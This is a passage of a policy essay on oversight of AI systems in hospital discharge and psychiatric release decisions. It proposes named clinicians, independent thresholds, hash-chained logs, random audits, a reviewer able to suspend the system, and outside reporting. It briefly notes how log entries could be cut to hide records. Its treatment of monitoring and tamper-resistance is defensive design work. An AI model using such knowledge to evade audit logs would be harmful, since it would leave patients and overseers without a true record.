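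The low ratings for patients affect the main result because the average for "individuals" combines the patient with the clinician. Suppose a respondent gives the clinician 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 3. Individuals then average 2 and organisations 3, although the clinician has the highest rating. The comparison therefore does not show that respondents blamed organisations more than they blamed a clinician who had reviewed the case.

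Respondents also had a stake in the answer. One wrote that they would never want to use AI if clinicians were held responsible at all. And a prescription is a different decision from a discharge. Still, the pattern of answers fits the sensible principle that people should be responsible for what they can control. A clinician cannot prevent a mistake in a case they never see, and usually has no say over the threshold even in the cases they do see.

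A hospital could apply this principle through a seven-part arrangement. Most of the parts have a partial precedent in healthcare or recent research.

### A named clinician for each decision

Five people had a part in Wickline's discharge: the Medi-Cal nurse, the doctor on the phone and three treating doctors. Each could blame the others, and an AI system adds the vendor and whoever chose the threshold to that list. The hospital should therefore name one clinician who answers for each release decision, including each refusal. That clinician must have examined the patient and be free to decide either way. Naming a clinician is not enough if, like the Utah physicians whose names appear on AI renewals, they have never met the patient.

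The main drawback of holding clinicians answerable for release decisions is that those who are worried about blame will keep more people, because wrongful detentions rarely come to light. The hospital can reduce this pressure by reviewing refusals to release as closely as releases, and by accepting responsibility itself for the software and its threshold.

### Thresholds set by people without a budget target

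A manager who has to free or fill beds should not choose the release threshold. The hospital could give that job to a small group of clinicians, patient representatives and at least one outsider, none of whom has a target for costs or length of stay. The group should publish the threshold and explain how it weighed an unsafe release against an unnecessary hold.

Only 5.3% of LaRocco and colleagues' respondents wanted AI companies to set the confidence level at which an AI system must pass a case to a clinician. About 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body that includes patients, but no single option had a majority.

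A group of this kind is slower to act than a manager. If the emergency department fills up on a Friday night, raising the threshold might be right for the patients waiting there, but the group may not meet until Tuesday. The group could approve a second threshold in advance for such emergencies, limit how long it applies, and require a report each time it is used.

### A log that an outsider can check

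The Medi-Cal form had spaces for the nurse's recommendation and the doctor's reason for refusing the full eight days, but both were blank. By the time of the trial, neither remembered the case, and the doctor could not say why he had chosen four days.

A useful log would record the information the AI system used, the software version, the output and the threshold in use at the time. It would also record what the clinician thought before and after seeing the output, and the reasons for any override. Two recent designs show how much of this is technically possible.

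*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a referral to a nursing facility, before the action takes effect. The software can approve the action, send it back for changes, block it or pass it to a person. Every type of task must have a named human owner and a way to pass on doubtful cases. Hospitals can adjust numerical limits only within ranges declared beforehand.

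ClinGuard's log uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a record's contents. If anyone alters a record, its hash no longer matches. Each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain after it. The system hashes the patient's data before the AI makes its proposal, which stops anyone from later adding a convenient fact and claiming it was there all along. But the hospital keeps its own log, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough access could still cut entries off the end. Sending the latest hash to an outside body every day would make this much harder to hide.

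Many AI agents explain their decisions in text, which may leave out what led to the decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Decision2Care that instead gives a probability for every option at each step. Fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions, such as ordering a test if the probability that it is needed reaches 0.5. The log records each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule. A reviewer can ask the same question again with the same information, or remove one result to see whether the answer changes.

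Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions. When the researchers removed two blood test results, its accuracy for pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports made no difference. In four cases it was confident but wrong, and they traced each mistake to a single imaging report. A reviewer could use the same method to check whether an AI system would still advise discharge with the night nurse's note added.

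Both groups used past records, not live care, and neither tested whether patients were safe to release. Wu and colleagues make no claim that ClinGuard improves safety or saves work. Re-running a decision shows only what influenced the AI, not whether the patient should have gone home. Keeping a detailed log requires storage, increases the risk to privacy and takes up minutes of clinicians' time as they write reasons. The log will also help patients' lawyers, which may be a drawback for hospitals but not for patients.

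### Random audits and the choice of auditor

The US government already makes some healthcare companies accept outside audits. When a company settles allegations of fraud, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services may ask it to sign a corporate integrity agreement, usually for five years. In return, the company can normally keep billing Medicare and other public programmes. Many agreements require the company to hire an independent review organisation to examine a sample of its bills.

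HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2026) with Recovery Center of USA requires reviewers to select 100 paid claims at random each year. They must use the first sample they draw, so nobody can keep drawing until the results look good. Nurses or doctors judge whether the care was medically necessary, and a claim with no supporting records counts as an error. If the reviewers use generative AI, they should explain how and certify that they checked its accuracy.

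The company chooses and pays its own reviewers, who may want to keep it as a client. To limit this conflict of interest, the agreement requires reviewers to certify that they are independent and list all their work for the company, and it lets the inspector general reject or replace them. These safeguards would probably catch an obvious tie. They would be less useful against a reviewer who gives the company the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and many release decisions are close.

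Acadia, the psychiatric hospital chain, signed an agreement of this kind in 2019 as part of a $17 million settlement over Medicaid bills in West Virginia. The company had charged for urine and blood tests that an outside laboratory carried out, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2019). Allegations that Acadia kept patients too long led to a separate settlement in 2024. An audit of laboratory bills would not have shown whether psychiatric patients could go home.

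A closer model is the oversight of Universal Health Services, which owned nearly 200 psychiatric hospitals and treatment centres. In 2020 it agreed to pay $117 million to settle allegations that included failing to discharge patients who no longer needed inpatient care. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. According to the Department of Justice, the inspector general selected a monitor to assess the company's protections for patients and report back. Although the company had to retain the monitor, it could not pick a lenient one. A separate organisation reviewed the company's claims every year.

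A hospital that uses AI in release decisions could let a regulator choose its auditor, and could pay the auditor through a fund shared with other hospitals. The auditor should sample both patients who left and patients who stayed. Reviewing paid claims can reveal unnecessary days in hospital, but a premature release produces no claim for the days of care the patient missed. If each case takes an hour, reviewing 100 from each group every year would take one clinician about five weeks a year. Even if the auditor found no errors in 100 cases from one group, the error rate in that group could still be about 3%, so the hospital may need a larger sample.

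### A reviewer who can stop the system

An auditor can report a fault in the system, but someone needs the power to act on the report. Correcting the decision about one patient leaves the fault in place for the next. The hospital needs a senior clinician who can suspend the system, on one ward or everywhere, without first asking the executives who bought it.

The Recovery Center agreement offers a model for the reviewer's independence, but not for the power to suspend. The company's compliance officer cannot run its finance or legal department or report to either, and can go directly to the board at any time. A hospital could give its reviewer the same protections and allow only the board to reverse a suspension.

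ClinGuard's design automatically reduces what the AI may do alone when measured results get worse. This would help with errors that the hospital can measure, but it might never respond to wrongful detentions, which the hospital's records do not show.

Any power to stop the system is usable only if the ward can work without it. The hospital therefore has to pay for enough staff to assess patients unaided, and give them regular practice doing so. This reduces the savings that may have been the reason for buying the system.

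### Reports to an outside body

If hospitals don't share their mistakes, each one that uses the same product has to discover the same fault separately. Current American guidance encourages reporting but does not require it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private non-profit that accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety events, and the assessment of risk and bias. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe it as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

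In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for responsible AI use (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). CHAI published accompanying playbooks on subjects such as oversight committees and vendor supervision. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) points out that the certification assesses whether an organisation has sound governance and responsible-use practices, but does not evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses of them are appropriate. A hospital might therefore earn the certificate while using a threshold that keeps patients too long. The Joint Commission also charges the hospitals it assesses, so its position resembles that of the reviewers whom companies hire under integrity agreements.

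The Recovery Center agreement requires the company to report a probable violation of healthcare law to the inspector general within 30 days, along with the root cause and what it has done to prevent another. A hospital could report AI errors in the same format, but it would need to cover more than probable violations, because a mistaken discharge may not break any law. It could report every serious injury that occurs soon after a patient's release, every detention that an outside reviewer ends, and every change to the threshold.

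Staff may report less if they expect punishment. A body that collects reports to warn other hospitals may therefore learn more than one that also imposes fines. Another body must then have the power to penalise a hospital that hides its mistakes.

### Notice to the patient

Patients can't challenge an assessment they don't know about. The notice of the decision should state in plain words that software assessed the patient, what it predicted and whether the clinician agreed. It should also name someone outside the hospital who can review the decision, and give a phone number and a deadline that a sick person can meet.

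A signed notice should not excuse the hospital. Respondents in LaRocco and colleagues' study gave consenting patients the least responsibility of any party, and a patient on a locked ward is even less free to refuse.

Notifying patients also has drawbacks. Some will find a risk score upsetting, and someone who already distrusts the staff may trust them less after reading that a computer rated him dangerous. An independent advocate could help explain the score. More patients will also ask for reviews, and the hospital has to pay for enough reviewers to handle them.

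### A day on a psychiatric ward

In a hypothetical case, the NHS pays a private hospital in England for each day a patient stays. A 30-year-old man is on the ninth day of a 28-day detention for assessment. He pushed a nurse on his first night but has been calm since. The hospital has adopted all seven parts of the arrangement. Its AI system estimates the risk that a patient will seriously hurt someone within 30 days of leaving, and advises against release if that risk is above 5%.

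| Time | What happens | Who knows the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The AI estimates a 12% risk and advises against release. | Nobody; the log stores it |
| 09:00 | The consultant psychiatrist examines him and writes that he could go home with daily visits. | Nobody |
| 10:00 | She opens the estimate, changes her mind and refuses release. | The consultant and the senior nurse |
| 11:00 | He receives a notice with the estimate, the threshold and her reasons. An advocate helps him object. | The patient and his advocate as well |
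| 13:00 | A psychiatrist from another hospital examines him, then phones his sister, who has a room for him. | The outside psychiatrist does not know it yet |
| 14:30 | The outside psychiatrist opens the log, which lists him as homeless. With the sister's address added, the estimate falls to 4%. | Everyone above |
| 15:30 | The consultant discharges him, with a nurse's visit the next morning. | Everyone above |
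| 17:00 | The safety reviewer finds three more patients wrongly listed as homeless and suspends the system on the ward. | The safety reviewer as well |

The consultant can overrule the AI at any point, because its advice has no legal force. The hospital's finance director cannot overrule her and sees only monthly totals. The outside psychiatrist cannot discharge the patient under English law, so the review works by giving the consultant new evidence and recording any disagreement.

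If the consultant had still refused, the patient would have had other ways to seek discharge. The hospital must appoint a panel that can discharge him, and it should not employ the panel's members. The tribunal can also discharge him, and should hear his case within a week of his application. If his sister is legally his nearest relative, she can order his discharge with 72 hours' notice, unless the consultant certifies that he would probably be dangerous. None of them can change the software, so the hospital also needs the safety reviewer.

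The consultant's note at 09:00 lets an outsider see that she changed her mind after reading the AI system's estimate and before learning anything new about the man. Without the note, the file would show only that she and the system agreed he should stay.

If the sister had said on the phone that she was afraid of her brother, the outside psychiatrist might have supported the detention, and the tribunal would have had a better reason to consider than a score. He could still be dangerous with an estimate of 4%. If that estimate is accurate, about one in 25 patients who receive it would seriously hurt someone. If he did, the consultant would have to answer for her judgement and the hospital for its threshold, and the log would show what each of them knew that afternoon.

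### When the risk is an early medical discharge

The 81-year-old woman on an ordinary ward needs the same seven parts in a different order. The detained man starts the review by objecting to the decision, but the woman may never object, so the hospital has to start the check itself, either at random or because of a warning sign, such as her living alone.

The check should also take place before the patient leaves, because she may fall at home before a later one. Wickline protested her discharge and was discharged anyway, so a nurse or physiotherapist should be able to pause the discharge until the named doctor has watched the patient climb a step.

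If a reviewer is late, the safer response differs between the two patients. The consultant should decide the man's case again without waiting, because he should not lose another night of liberty over a psychiatrist's missed appointment. The woman can stay another night if she agrees. If the hospital pauses 100 of 1,000 discharges and half of those patients stay one more night, the cost is $50,000 at the earlier figure of $1,000 a night. Patients waiting in the emergency department would also lose the use of those 50 bed-nights.

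The named doctor should remain responsible for the patient for several days after she goes home. Someone should phone her the next morning, ask whether she has fallen, and be able to bring her back without a new referral. The hospital would also learn from these calls about some outcomes that its records miss. The calls matter most in England, where no tribunal or fast appeal can review her discharge.

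### Whether review prolongs detention

A serious objection to this arrangement is that extra checks would keep patients detained for longer. This would be true if the hospital reviewed every release in advance. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the hospital released 900, of whom 895 were safe. If each of the 900 waited half a day for an outside reviewer, they would spend a total of 450 more days in detention, almost all of it unnecessary.

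Reviewing refusals does not prolong detention, because those patients are staying anyway. The hospital held 100 patients, of whom 85 were safe to release. If reviewers helped 40 of the 85 leave a week sooner, they would prevent 280 days of detention. Releases could go ahead immediately, and reviewers could check a random sample afterwards.

Checking afterwards would not stop the five dangerous releases in the example, so a hospital could keep advance review for patients who have recently been seriously violent, whatever the AI's estimate, and complete that review within a few hours. It should not require advance review whenever a clinician overrules the AI's advice against release, because agreeing with the AI would then be quicker than disagreeing, and clinicians under pressure would learn to agree.

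### Whether small hospitals can staff it

Small hospitals have a stronger case. In the United States, critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, have no more than 25 beds and may have one doctor on duty at night. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said that health systems of all sizes and resources should be able to use the guidance, according to HIT Consultant (2025). Small hospitals can also apply for the certification. But a small hospital that follows the guidance may still have no second psychiatrist.

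Hospitals can share much of the work. If ten small hospitals each made 1,000 release decisions a year and audited 3% of them, at an hour per case, the audits would take 300 hours a year, less than two months of one clinician's time. If each hospital also had two disputed refusals a month, a shared rota of outside psychiatrists would have 20 cases a month, less than one a day. The psychiatrists could do some of these by video, though a video call is a poor way to judge how someone behaves on a ward. The hospitals could also buy software together, which would give them a better chance of making the vendor provide a proper log.

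When hospitals pool their audits, the combined results can still hide a problem at one of them. Each hospital also needs the named clinician to be in the building, with enough time to examine the patient. A hospital that cannot provide that can still use AI to draft discharge notes or find out who needs transport home, while leaving the risk estimate switched off.
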